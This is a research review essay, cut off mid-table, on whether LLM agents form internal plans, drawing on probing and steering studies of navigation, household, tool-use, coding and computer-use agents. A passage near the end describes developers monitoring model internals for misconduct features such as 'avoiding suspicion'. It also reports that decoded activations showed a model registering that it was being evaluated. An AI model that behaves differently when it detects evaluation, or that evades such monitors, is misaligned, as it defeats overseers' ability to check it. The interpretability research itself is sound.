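Suppose a model working on the date bug decides in the first round to change the function and then the files that call it. In the tenth round, it opens one of those files. It may be rereading a plan it wrote earlier. (Codex gives the model a tool for writing and updating a plan, and sends its earlier reasoning back to it.) It may be recomputing the plan, because the edited function and the failing tests are enough to suggest the next step. Or it may be holding a latent plan that it formed while processing the bug report.

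A model can hold a plan across rounds even if it starts afresh each time. In a transformer like these, the activity at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so if the beginning of the prompt stays the same, the activity there does too. Later tokens can use that activity in every round, just as the words of a couplet can use a rhyme stored at the line break. Codex keeps the old prompt intact at the start of the new one so that the server can save and reuse this computation. Reuse reduces the computation needed in each round, but a server that repeated the computation would arrive at the same activity.

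A model may lose an internal plan when the program running it changes the conversation history. When the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far, which may remove the tokens at which the model formed its plan. The list includes an encrypted item that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation.

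When an agent opens the right file, it could be holding a plan internally from an earlier step, recomputing the plan, or rereading it in its context. An observer couldn't tell which from the action alone, and only the first would be a latent plan that lasts across steps.

### Reading a whole route at once

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal in text grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. Before each move, the model receives the current grid, reasons briefly in writing and gives one direction. The prompt contains no earlier moves or reasoning, and the model can't draw on its earlier internal activity, so it must recompute any plan at every move. The study can therefore measure how far ahead a plan reaches at one moment, but not how long the plan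 lasts.

Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to read the next ten moves from the model's activity at three tokens, either just before the model starts reasoning or just after it finishes. The probe is a small transformer, so it might do some of the planning itself. To limit this, the researchers made it predict all ten moves at once, so it couldn't base its prediction of the sixth move on its prediction of the fifth. They also compared probes with one, two and four layers. If the probe were solving the grid itself, larger versions should do consistently better, but the two-layer probe was the best overall.

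A prediction of *N* moves counts as correct only if all *N* match the route the agent then takes. The two-layer probe predicted one move with 41.5% accuracy before the agent reasoned and 66.5% afterward, but for routes of five moves or more, it was more accurate before reasoning. The table compares its accuracy before reasoning with two ways of guessing.

| Moves that must all match | Probe before reasoning | Random guessing, 0.25<sup>*N*</sup> | First move, then straight on |
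|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 25% | 41.5% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 0.098% | 8.2% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 0.024% | 5.5% |
| 7 | 3.8% | 0.006% | 3.6% |

The probe beats random guessing by a factor of about 75 at five moves and more than 600 at seven, but random guessing is a weak baseline. Routes to a goal often run straight for several squares, so much of the route can be predicted from the first move. The last column shows a hypothetical baseline that gets the first move right as often as the probe and then keeps predicting the same direction. If routes continue straight at two out of three steps, this baseline does about as well as the probe, although it has no information beyond the next move. The two-thirds figure is an assumption, so the column shows only that a model could get such scores without a longer plan, not that this model lacks one. Hanna and Ameisen's objection to decoding future words applies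 here too.

A fairer baseline would be a probe that sees only the grid, like the one Bush and colleagues used for Sokoban. Scoring only the routes that contain a turn would also help. The numbers are also small, since 5.0% and 3.8% of the 300 test routes are about 15 and 11 routes, and the average route was only 4.93 moves long.

### From the route to the next move

The probe decoded routes of up to four moves more accurately after the model had reasoned, but longer routes more accurately before. The accuracy of another probe, which reconstructs the grid from the model's activity, fell from about 75% before reasoning to 60% after. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the wider surroundings towards the choice of the next action.

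This looks like a planner handing over to an executor, but it could also result from where the probe reads. After the model has reasoned, the probe reads the last tokens before it gives a single direction, and these tokens don't need to represent later moves. The longer route may still be represented at the reasoning tokens, which the probe doesn't cover. The improvement for the next move also fits Xu and colleagues' finding that answers appear late in written reasoning.

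It isn't clear whether the model uses the longer routes that the probe reads before the model starts reasoning. Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal to a different square and copied activity between the original and altered runs. Copying one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 runs, even at the tokens the probe had read. Copying every layer did change it, but the main text reports this only for the tokens that describe the grid and the token just before the action. Those seem to exclude the end of the prompt, where the probe found the longer routes, although an appendix states that copying every layer always worked. Copying every layer at the grid's tokens is also much like showing the model a different grid, so it reveals little about plans.

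In preliminary tests, the researchers hid parts of the grid and gave the model its full history. The model repeatedly retraced its steps and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. Its written reasoning was almost entirely about the next step from the current square and hardly ever about past moves. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, behaved similarly. An agent that can reread its history may therefore still choose each move mostly from its present position.

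### The same history with and without a plan

In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) followed the effect of a written plan over several rounds. Their agents worked in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. Before the agent's second action, the researchers asked it to list the actions it would take, and they kept the request and the answer in its history.

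Next, they replayed the run without this exchange. The agent's comments, actions and observations stayed the same, and the researchers discarded whatever the model produced during the replay so that both histories continued to follow the original run. They call this replay pairing. Before each action, they compared the model's activity at the last token of the two prompts:

contrast = 1 − cos(*h*<sub>A</sub>, *h*<sub>B</sub>)

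Here *h*<sub>A</sub> is the activity when the history includes the plan exchange, and *h*<sub>B</sub> is the activity when it doesn't. The contrast is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

In Llama-3.1-70B, the average contrast across 80 tasks and 15 of the model's layers fell from 0.453 before the first action after the exchange to 0.110 before the next one. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell similarly, from 0.382 to 0.068, across 20 tasks. The pattern was much the same for plans of three or four actions as for plans of six to eight. If the contrast mainly reflected the part of the plan still to be carried out, it should have fallen more slowly for the longer plans.

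A steep fall might happen with any exchange, even one without a plan. At the first measurement, one history ends with the exchange and the other lacks it. One action later, both end with the same action and observation, which probably have a large effect on the activity at the last token. Mehta and Datta point out that the histories also differ in length and token positions, and they call for comparisons with filler text of equal length and with shuffled plans.

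The replay can also regain part of the plan from the agent's comments. If an agent that has just planned writes "I have the potato, so next I'll heat it", that comment goes into both histories. The runs then become more alike because the replay has regained some of the plan, not because the original run has lost it.

Reasoning models make this problem worse because they repeat parts of the plan in their written reasoning. Deleting that reasoning only from the replay doesn't solve it. In a model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, this deletion created a contrast of about 0.02 at one layer before there was any plan. In Qwen3-32B, another reasoning model, the contrast grew over time and reached about 0.13 in the latest rounds. This result comes from only 15 tasks with longer runs, so it isn't a controlled comparison with Llama, but it shows that the fall isn't universal.

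Mehta and Datta also looked at 31 runs in which another language model judged that the agent had departed from its plan. On average, the contrast dropped below 0.05 about four and a half steps before the departure. The contrast fell in all six types of task, however, so the same drop may well occur when agents keep to their plans. Without a comparison with those runs, it is unclear whether agents stray because the plan's influence has faded.

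### Keeping the plan and losing the rest

Replay pairing leaves out the plan from the start. In a separate experiment, Mehta and Datta instead removed old messages while Llama-3.1-70B was working, as a program might when the prompt gets too long. Each row of the table covers 150 runs. Every shortened history also kept the opening instructions.

| What the agent could see | Runs completed |
|---|---|
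| Full history | 56.7% |
| Four latest messages | 22.0% |
| Four latest messages and the plan exchange | 20.7% |
| Four latest messages and occasional reminders of the plan | 24.7% |

Keeping the plan did not restore success. The difference between 22.0% and 20.7% is only two runs, so it isn't evidence that keeping the plan did harm.

Shortening the history also removed the record of what the agent had seen and done, so this result doesn't show that the agent lost its plan. An agent may still have a plan to find a potato, heat it and put it on the table, but be unable to continue because the shortened history no longer includes where the potato was or whether it has been heated. The agents in this test also used a different prompt from those in the replay experiment, so the two sets of results can't be combined directly.

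The fall in contrast doesn't show forgetting either. The replay never contained the plan exchange, so the comparison measures the effect of having the exchange, not of losing it. Mehta and Datta suggest a better design, in which both runs first see the plan and only one later loses it. A small contrast can also matter a great deal, as the slight shift between tea and coffee did in the coffee-making network. The researchers measured only the last token of the prompt, so the plan could remain available at its own tokens for the model to use when a choice depends on it.

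Attempts to strengthen the plan's influence had no clear effect. Steering Llama-3.1-70B along the direction that separated the two histories changed its success rate from 54.7% to 56.0%, well within the noise, and stronger steering lowered it slightly. Repeatedly putting the plan's text back into the history changed the number of solved tasks by at most one in 30. The agents may have been failing for reasons other than the lack of a plan.

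Tasks with two equally good plans would help to distinguish whether an agent holds a plan internally, recomputes it at each step or rereads it from its own text. A researcher could let the agent write down one plan and carry out a step common to both, then block later tokens from attending to the plan's words. If the agent had been rereading or recomputing the plan, it should now follow either plan about equally often. If it still follows its original choice, some other part of its history must store that choice. The test requires that the agent's comments contain no hints about the plan, since the agent could otherwise reread it there.

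### Which call supplies which

An agent's tool calls often depend on one another. For example, an online shop's agent may look up a customer, receive an ID number and use it to fetch an order. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) tested whether a linear probe could read such dependencies from Qwen3-32B's activations. They scored the probe by AUC, a measure of yes-or-no classification on which guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

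The probe scored 0.869 on 1,129 pairs of calls. A classifier given only the order of the calls scored 0.792, and one also given tool names and overlapping text scored 0.830. The model's activity therefore contains some information about dependencies beyond these cues. The probe seems to respond to the pattern of dependencies more than to particular values. Swapping one ID number for another barely changed the pattern it found, while replacing a call's result with an empty one changed it clearly. But only 32 of the 120 swaps affected a value that a later call needed.

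The probe can read these dependencies from the model's internal activity, but the model didn't necessarily plan them. The probe uses activity from the end of both calls, when the model has already written the later one, so it may be detecting how the calls fit together as the model worked it out by looking back. To show planning, a probe would have to predict that the later call will depend on the earlier one before the model writes the later call.

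Sun and Kazakov also copied activity at the earlier call from one run into another. This slightly shifted the probe's reading at the later call but never changed the agent's next call. Their definition of dependency covers only values that the agent reuses. If a coding agent runs the tests because it has just edited a file, the second action clearly depends on the first, but it doesn't count unless the agent copies something from the edit's output into the test command.

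### Needing a tool without calling it

Before a model can plan a series of tool calls, it has to decide whether to make one. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied this decision in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using arithmetic problems with a calculator and factual questions with a search tool. The study counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. By this standard, Llama-3.2-3B needed the calculator for 2,085 of 4,000 arithmetic problems but called it for only 526 of them.

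Cheng and colleagues trained one linear probe to read whether the model needed a tool (the necessity probe) and another to read whether it would call one (the action probe). In the late layers at the last token before the model replies, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles. They then traced individual cases in two models. In most mismatches between need and action, the necessity probe was right but the model acted wrongly. Steering along the action probe's direction corrected 66% to 100% of the wrong decisions, depending on the model and the kind of error.

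Judgement and action might therefore be separate, with one process detecting that the model needs help and another selecting the action with little use of that information. The chess network similarly found solutions that its later layers overrode.

A simpler explanation is that the necessity probe detects how hard a question looks. 867 × 671 looks harder than 21 + 59, and a model can represent that difference without judging its own abilities. The probe learned from the researchers' labels which features go with failure, but the model may never have made that connection. The necessity probes also did worse on factual questions, whose wording reveals less about their difficulty. Tracing individual cases doesn't show which explanation is right. A probe trained on the correct answers will tend to be right more often than the model's behaviour, so most errors will seem to arise between judgement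 and action.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found a similar signal in six models. Before the models began to reply, a probe could predict with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.96 whether they needed a tool. These models usually made the opposite mistake, calling tools too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. The researchers also trained a second probe only to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, and used each probe to decide whether to prompt a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer directly or to call a tool. At similar numbers of calls, the model answered 84.8% of tasks correctly with the tool-need probe and 82.2% with the difficulty probe. Apparent difficulty could therefore account for much of the signal, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out.

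Steering along the necessity direction would be a more direct test. If the model's internal judgement influences its actions, changing that judgement should change how often it calls the tool. Cheng and colleagues decided against steering because no output faithfully shows what a model judges internally, but this test only requires counting tool calls.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, came closer to this test by using tasks where each choice affects later ones. In a five-by-five grid, the agent discovers obstacles and remembers those it has found. They used a linear probe to predict which of the four moves would leave the shortest route to the goal, given what the agent had seen so far. Across three models, including GPT-OSS-20B, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of situations. The reverse happened in fewer than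 2%.

The probe has to rank particular moves, so apparent difficulty can't explain this result. It also did well when the agent had to go around an obstacle and simple distance to the goal favoured the wrong move. If the model itself ranks the moves, it is evaluating actions in Bush and colleagues' sense. But the map of the grid is easy to read from the model's activity, and on such a small board the probe might compute part of the ranking from the map.

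Steering along the probe's direction had weak and inconsistent effects on the agent's choices, much as Shafran and Geva found for directions that are easy to read. Luo and colleagues had more success with a direction learned from how the model's activity changes when the values of its options change. In a simulated online shop, steering this way under the probe's guidance raised the average reward of Qwen2.5-32B from 0.358 to 0.452. Steering can therefore make the information affect the model's choices, even if the model doesn't normally use it well. In the grid, however, the researchers learned the direction by marking a square as blocked or free, which changes the map as well as the value of each move. Steering may have worked there by making the model act as if there were a wall, without changing any separate judgement about which move was best.

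## Coding agents: what the model represents about edits it has not made

Repairing software takes longer than crossing a grid or heating a potato, so a coding agent has more reason to look ahead. In the date bug from the introduction, the question is whether the model's internal activity already carries information about later edits while the model is still reading files. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity predicts the results of edits up to about 25 steps ahead.

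Two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, worked on 1,231 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of real bug reports and change requests. With up to ten attempts per task, this produced 22,714 recorded runs. The median run had 52 steps, each a command and its result, but only two edits, because agents spend most of their time reading code and running tests.

After every edit, Silva and colleagues saved that version of the program and checked four things:

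- whether the code parses or compiles;
- whether it passes the benchmark's tests;
- whether fewer tests fail than at the start;
- whether a test that passed at the start now fails.

Each answer holds until the next edit. The researchers trained linear probes to read the current answer from the residual stream at five of the models' 40 layers. They put all attempts at a task in either the training set or the test set, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising tasks. The table gives the AUC at the best of the five layers.

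| Property of the current program | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Passes the tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fewer failing tests | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Breaks a passing test | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

For every property except the first, the probes did worst at the first layer, best around the 21st or 31st, and less well again at the last. The probes also kept much of their accuracy on the other benchmark. Those for passing the tests scored between 0.65 and 0.78 there without retraining.

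The results differ for the first property, whether the program parses. Nearly all the Verified programs do, which leaves little to predict. On Pro, which covers several programming languages, the probe already scored 0.76 for Laguna at the first layer, where the network has done very little processing, but its score fell to about chance when it was applied to Verified. The probe may just have recognised languages or projects whose code often fails to compile.

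### How much of this could come from the history

The models had access to a lot of information that makes the other three properties easier to predict. If the agent has just run the tests, their results are in its prompt. Even without test results, knowing whether the agent has edited anything yet helps. Before the first edit, the bug is still there, no failing test has been fixed and no passing test has been broken, so the answer is "no" for all three properties.

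This can raise the AUC a lot. If half of the recorded moments come before the first edit, and the program passes its tests in half of the moments after it, a detector that uses only whether the agent has made an edit would score 0.83. It would rank every passing moment above the two thirds of failing moments that come before the edit, and tie it with the remaining third. These proportions are invented, so the match with Qwen's score is a coincidence, but they show that a probe could reach this range by detecting only whether the agent has made an edit, not whether the code is right.

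The probes could still be reading a real assessment of the program. Silva and colleagues' only control was to retrain them on shuffled labels, which lowered the AUC to 0.50. That rules out a probe that finds patterns in noise. However, shuffling also removes any connection between the labels and the number of edits, the test results and task difficulty, so this control can't show which of these the original probes used.

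### Predicting the program 25 steps later

For the claim about foresight, Silva and colleagues trained separate probes to predict the same properties some number of steps later. The approximate results for passing the tests with Laguna were:

| Steps ahead | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

They call the distance over which this works the "latent programming horizon". The curves stop falling steeply at roughly 25 steps, where they are still above chance. On Pro, the probes predicted the result almost as well 50 steps ahead as 25 steps ahead.

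This is a much greater distance than Xu and colleagues found in written reasoning, where probes usually could not predict the exact words more than a few tokens ahead. But Silva and colleagues' probes predict a yes-or-no answer that often stays the same for a long time.

In a hypothetical run on the date bug with the median 52 steps and two edits, the agent changes the function at step 20, which doesn't fix the bug, and changes it again at step 36, after which all the tests pass. At each step, we use a probe to predict whether the program will pass five steps later. This gives 47 predictions, and the correct answer differs from the program's current status in only five of them, at steps 31 to 35. A probe that detected only whether the program passes now, with no information about the second edit, would be right 42 times out of 47.

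Copying the present answer works less well for predictions further ahead. At 25 steps, it would be right in only 10 of the 27 possible predictions for this run, though it would always be right in a run that never succeeds. Slowly changing labels could therefore explain much of the accuracy at short distances and the steep fall that follows, but they are a weaker explanation for why accuracy levels off above chance.

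### Difficult tasks look like failing runs

A flat curve suggests that the probes are using something that stays constant throughout a run, such as the difficulty of the task. If a bug is hard, its tests will probably still be failing in 25 steps and in 50.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example with two bugs from the web framework Django. An agent fixed one of them in nine attempts out of ten and the other in one out of ten. Now take a predictor that never looks at a run and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. Comparing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs:

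- in 81 pairs, the failure is from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor is right;
- in 18 pairs, both are from the same task, so the predictor is tied and gets half a point each time;
- in one pair, the failure is from the easy task and the success from the hard one, so the predictor is wrong.

The total is 90 points out of 100, so the AUC is 0.90. Within either task, the AUC is exactly 0.50 because the predictor can't distinguish one attempt from another.

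Splitting the data by task doesn't prevent this, because a probe can learn what hard tasks have in common. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an earlier predictor that used only the problem statement and reached 0.786 on unseen SWE-bench Verified tasks. Difficulty could also explain why the probes worked on a second benchmark.

They then tested the idea on Silva and colleagues' Verified runs. They trained linear probes on the models' activity after one, three, five and ten rounds to predict whether the run would eventually succeed. They compared runs within the same task, which excluded tasks where all of a model's attempts ended the same way (about 59% of tasks for Laguna and 65% for Qwen). The average AUC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. The Laguna data were enough to rule out an AUC above roughly 0.55, but not a weaker signal. From the same activity, they could identify almost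 perfectly which software project the agent was working on.

This makes difficulty the most likely source of most of the long-range accuracy, but it isn't a direct test of the 25-step result. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted the final outcome from early in the run, while Silva and colleagues predicted the state of the program from many different points. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also left out Laguna's runs of more than 16,000 tokens because of memory limits, whereas the look-ahead experiment used only runs of more than 50 steps. Information about a particular run also seems to build up later. A predictor that used the agent's visible behaviour instead of its activity reached 0.656 within tasks, but only when it had the whole run.

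Comparing attempts at the same task also can't detect a plan that is the same in every attempt. All ten attempts begin with the same prompt, so the model's activity while processing it is the same too. If the model settled on a plan while processing the bug report, all ten attempts would share that plan, and chance variation in what the model wrote afterwards would have to explain why some succeeded and others failed.

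### What would count as foresight about an edit

To separate foresight from these simpler explanations, one would want to compare Silva and colleagues' probes with:

- a predictor that knows the current state of the program, the step number and the number of edits so far;
- a predictor that reads the text of the session but not the model's activity;
- the same probes scored only on attempts at the same task;
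- the same probes scored only at moments when the next edit either does or doesn't change the answer, so that copying the present can't help.

If the probes still did well, they would have detected something about the results of edits the model had not yet made. That would be an estimate of the outcome rather than a plan, since none of the four properties concerns which file the agent will change or how. A coding model could contain a forecast that the tests will pass without representing any edit that would make them pass, just as the value head in the chess network estimates the chance of winning without giving a move.

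A more useful target would be which of the files it has already opened the agent edits next. The test could compare different attempts at the same task. In one attempt, the agent might repair the date function, and in another it might strip the time zone from each date before calling the function. If a probe could distinguish these attempts after the agent had read the code but before it had written anything about its approach, task difficulty couldn't explain the result.

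Silva and colleagues didn't change the models' activity, so they can't say whether the agents use the information the probes detect. They acknowledge this and suggest steering along a probe's direction and checking the effect on the edit. If steering improved the code, the result might be hard to interpret, because many changes to its activity could make a model more careful. It would be more informative to copy activity from the attempt that repairs the function into the one that strips the time zone, and see whether the agent changes its approach.

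### Planning for one token in a short program

Interventions exist for much smaller programming tasks. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, studied Gemma-2-2B, a small model even by the standards of the time, as it wrote single functions. They broke its activity into features and counted a feature as planning for a later token if it met two conditions:

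1. The later token is among the ten or so tokens that the feature promotes most strongly.
2. Subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes the next token and at least one token in between, and the later token disappears from the output.

If the feature affects the later token only immediately before the model writes it, the case is classed as improvisation. The analysis also excludes cases where the later token already appears in the prompt or the intervention makes the model write nonsense.

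One task is to join a list of digits into the largest possible number. The model begins by writing `digits` and then calls `sort` on it. A feature that promotes "sort" is active just before the model writes `digits`. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model began with `max_num =` instead, never sorted the list, and failed the tests. The upcoming call seems to have determined which word the model wrote first, much as "accountant" determines "an".

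In another task, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature promoting "1" was active eight tokens before the model used that index. Without that feature, the model closed the bracket early, without specifying what to sort by.

The most ambitious example is harder to believe. The model calculates the *n*-th tetrahedral number with the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. Suppressing features for "2" made it start a recursive solution instead, which failed. Nainani and colleagues trace this plan back to the first network layer at the word "find" in the prompt. But "find" comes before the words that say what to find, so the model could not yet have chosen a formula for tetrahedral numbers. The feature may influence the program in some general way, and suppressing it may have led the model to a different solution.

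This points to a weakness in the second condition. Any disturbance that makes a model write a different program is likely to change the next token and some later ones, and to remove a "2" that only the original program needed. Subtracting random features of the same strength would show how often this happens by chance.

Nainani and colleagues analysed 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve. The method classified 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The model also switched between the two within a single program, sometimes from one token to the next, and they found no clear rule for when it used each. When they gave the same model the couplet about the carrot, they observed only improvisation.

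The base version of the model, before instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only seven of the 13 planning tasks. In the tetrahedral task, it had features for "2" and for a minus sign, which led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features produced the right one. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans but doesn't create planning. That is plausible, but they had selected tasks that the tuned model could solve, so the base model was bound to look worse. Both groups of tasks are also small.

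These early results come from a model with about 2 billion parameters and cover horizons of only a few tokens within one function, so they don't show whether a current agent plans an edit before it opens the file. They suggest that there may be no single answer to whether this model plans when it writes code, even for one program.

### Training a model on planning without execution

Another way to look for two control levels is to train one and see whether the other improves. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, did something close to this with the model Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct inside the coding program Claude Code.

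Thangarajah and colleagues began with 576 successful runs by another open model, GLM-4.7. In each run, GLM-4.7 explored the code and wrote a plan, then carried it out. The researchers trained one copy of the Qwen model on the planning turns only and another on both the planning and execution turns. They tested each copy on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, either straight away or after asking it to write its own plan. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

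| Training | Without a written plan | With its own plan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 48.2% | +5.4 |
| Planning turns only | 53.8% | 53.2% | −0.6 |
| Planning and execution turns | 52.8% | 55.8% | +3.0 |

Training a copy of the model only on planning turns, which contained no edits, raised its score by 11 points when it worked without a plan. Writing a plan first did not improve this copy's score, but it did improve the score of the copy trained on both kinds of turn. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the first copy had learned habits such as how to divide up the work and when to stop exploring, which they call implicit planning, but had not learned to use an explicit plan.

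If so, planning and following a plan can be learned separately, which would be easier to explain if the two were at least partly separate inside the model. But the evidence for this is fairly weak. Each task has about 25 planning turns, and the plan has at most eight steps, so most of these turns must be spent searching and reading code. The 11-point gain could come from better searching or from practice with Claude Code's tools. Thangarajah and colleagues note that they did not test a copy trained only on execution turns. If that copy also gained about ten points without a plan, there would be little reason to credit planning.

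The last column of the table also complicates their account of explicit plans. The untrained model gained 5.4 points from its own plan, more than either trained copy. So the model could already use a plan, and training on both kinds of turn didn't increase the benefit on Claude Code. Perhaps the trained copies explore the code well enough that a separate planning phase helps them less. Training on planning turns alone may also have weakened the model's ability to follow a plan, which would be more interesting because it would be a dissociation between planning and execution. But each score has a sampling error of about two points, so the difference between −0.6 and +3.0 could easily be smaller or larger in a repeat.

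In the same study, the untrained model solved 57.8% of the tasks with plans written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 48.2% with its own plans. Better plans therefore help the same executor, although part of the benefit may come from what the stronger model found while exploring, such as the location of the bug. However, the planner in this study is separate by design, so the result doesn't show whether end-to-end trained agents separate planning from execution.

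The same kind of swap could test the trained copies. Each copy would write plans for the untrained model to carry out, and would carry out plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5. If training on planning turns improved only the copy's plans, and training on execution turns improved only its ability to follow another model's plans, that would be a behavioural double dissociation. It would show that the two abilities can improve separately, but not where in the network either is located.

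### Steering between thinking and acting

A coding agent also has to decide when to stop investigating and make a change. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) examined this problem through the observable behavior of 19 models. In *TACT*, Sui, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for it in models' internal activity. They distinguish overthinking, in which an agent keeps reasoning about information it already has, from overacting, in which it issues commands without taking in recent results or gathering new evidence.

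They labelled steps as overthinking, overacting or well balanced, and found one direction leading from balanced activity towards overthinking and another towards overacting. These directions separated the kinds of step with an AUC of about 0.9. During new runs, the method measures how far each step has moved along the two directions and pulls it back if it has gone too far. Across three benchmarks, this raised the average share of tasks solved by 5.8 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B and by 4.8 for Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. It also reduced the number of steps by up to 26%.

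This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because changing the activity changed how well the agents worked. But the result concerns the balance between deliberating and acting, not the content of a plan. Similarly, some features in the couplet experiments affected how soon a model rhymed but not which rhyme it chose. A single process could have an adjustable tendency to keep reasoning, so the two directions needn't belong to a separate planner and executor. The share of tasks solved would also rise if the agents stopped running out of steps, so it can't show whether planning and execution are separate.

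Steering of this kind doesn't always work. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tested steering as a way to reduce overthinking on medical questions in Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier could detect overthinking from the model's activity with 71.6% accuracy, but the main set of 29 steering set-ups had almost no effect on the number of correct answers. These set-ups applied a fixed change, whereas Sui and colleagues adjust only the steps that have drifted. The tasks and models also differ, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results.

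The right correction probably depends on the stage of the work. In *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback*, Luan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that further investigation can help with an unfamiliar failure but delays the repair once an agent has enough evidence. Their system chooses among several steering policies at every turn and learns from whether the whole task succeeds. On two coding benchmarks, it did better than any fixed policy they tried.

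Making an agent take a particular action appears harder than shifting its general tendencies. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout from the last 12 tokens of an agent's reasoning predicted quite well how settled its choice of action was. Yet steering towards a chosen action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing all the activity at those tokens with activity from another run produced the chosen action in 20.8% of cases. If the same holds for coding agents, researchers may be able to make an agent stop deliberating long before they can make it choose a different edit.

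### What developers look for in their own models

These studies use open and mostly small models, while the most capable coding agents are private. Their developers do examine internal activity, mainly for signs of misconduct. One example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the summary in *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic decomposed the activity about two thirds of the way through the network into features and used gradients to estimate which ones influenced the model's behaviour. The features include "security bypass", "unsafe/risky code patterns" and "avoiding suspicion".

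Such features might reveal why an agent took a suspicious step in a long coding session. But they describe what kind of thing the model is doing, so a feature for risky code could be active whether the model planned the edit 20 steps earlier or decided on it just then.

A newer method might be better for finding plans because researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe a piece of activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. The reconstruction is good only if the description captures much of what the activity contains. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, reports that on 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems the descriptions showed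 Claude registering that it was being evaluated. It also warns that the descriptions can contain false claims and depend on which network layer is read.

For the date bug, a researcher could decode the agent's activity into text after it has read the code and look for a mention of an edit it hasn't yet made. The description might be wrong, or might be the describing model's own guess about what a programmer would do next, so it would need a causal test. The researcher could change "repair the function" to "strip the time zone before the call" in the description, use the second model to turn the new text back into activity, insert that activity into the agent, and see which file the agent edits.

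## Computer-use models and robot policies: from an image to a click or a movement

A coding agent acts by writing text, so both its choice of a file and the command that opens it are in words. A computer-use model receives a screenshot and responds with an action such as a mouse click at a particular point. Deciding to press "Save" and finding the "Save" button seem like different tasks, so these models are a natural place to look for separate planning and execution levels.

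### What one step contains

Ant Group's *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that operates phones, websites and desktop computers. The larger version, with 27 billion parameters, completes 80.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark run on a real desktop system. At each step, the model receives a screenshot, writes some reasoning and then gives an action, which consists of a type, such as click or scroll, and the details that type needs, such as a position. A program carries out the action, and the model then receives the next screenshot along with all its earlier reasoning.

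Some models also write a plan. In *LiteGUI* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), each step contains reasoning, a list of subtasks and an action. The list might include "enter the target URL" and "log into the account", and the action might be a click at (521, 41). The list goes back into the model at later steps, so the list can record progress that the latest screenshot doesn't show.

UI-Venus-2 starts from a general model for images and text, and its training has three stages:

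1. The model learns from a large collection of recorded sessions.
2. Separate copies practise different jobs by reinforcement learning. One copy only finds things on the screen, another solves CAPTCHAs, and the others operate phones, websites or desktops.
3. A single final model learns from all the copies. It writes its own responses, and the copy for that job scores them token by token.

In the last stage of training, if the model chose the right type of action but the wrong details, training puts more weight on the action. If the model chose the wrong type, training concentrates on the type and leaves out the details, because the position of a click is irrelevant when the model should have scrolled.

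This makes "trained end to end" a slightly loose description. If researchers found a distinct part of the final model that locates buttons, it might come from the copy trained only on that task. Separating an action's type from its details also doesn't separate planning from execution, since choosing "click" settles only one action.

Wu and colleagues rewarded the subtask list and the action separately, so we can compare what each reward improved. The table shows their results for a 2-billion-parameter model. ScreenSpot-Pro tests only whether a model can find a described element, while the other two benchmarks test whole tasks.

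| Reward | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld | Lite-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
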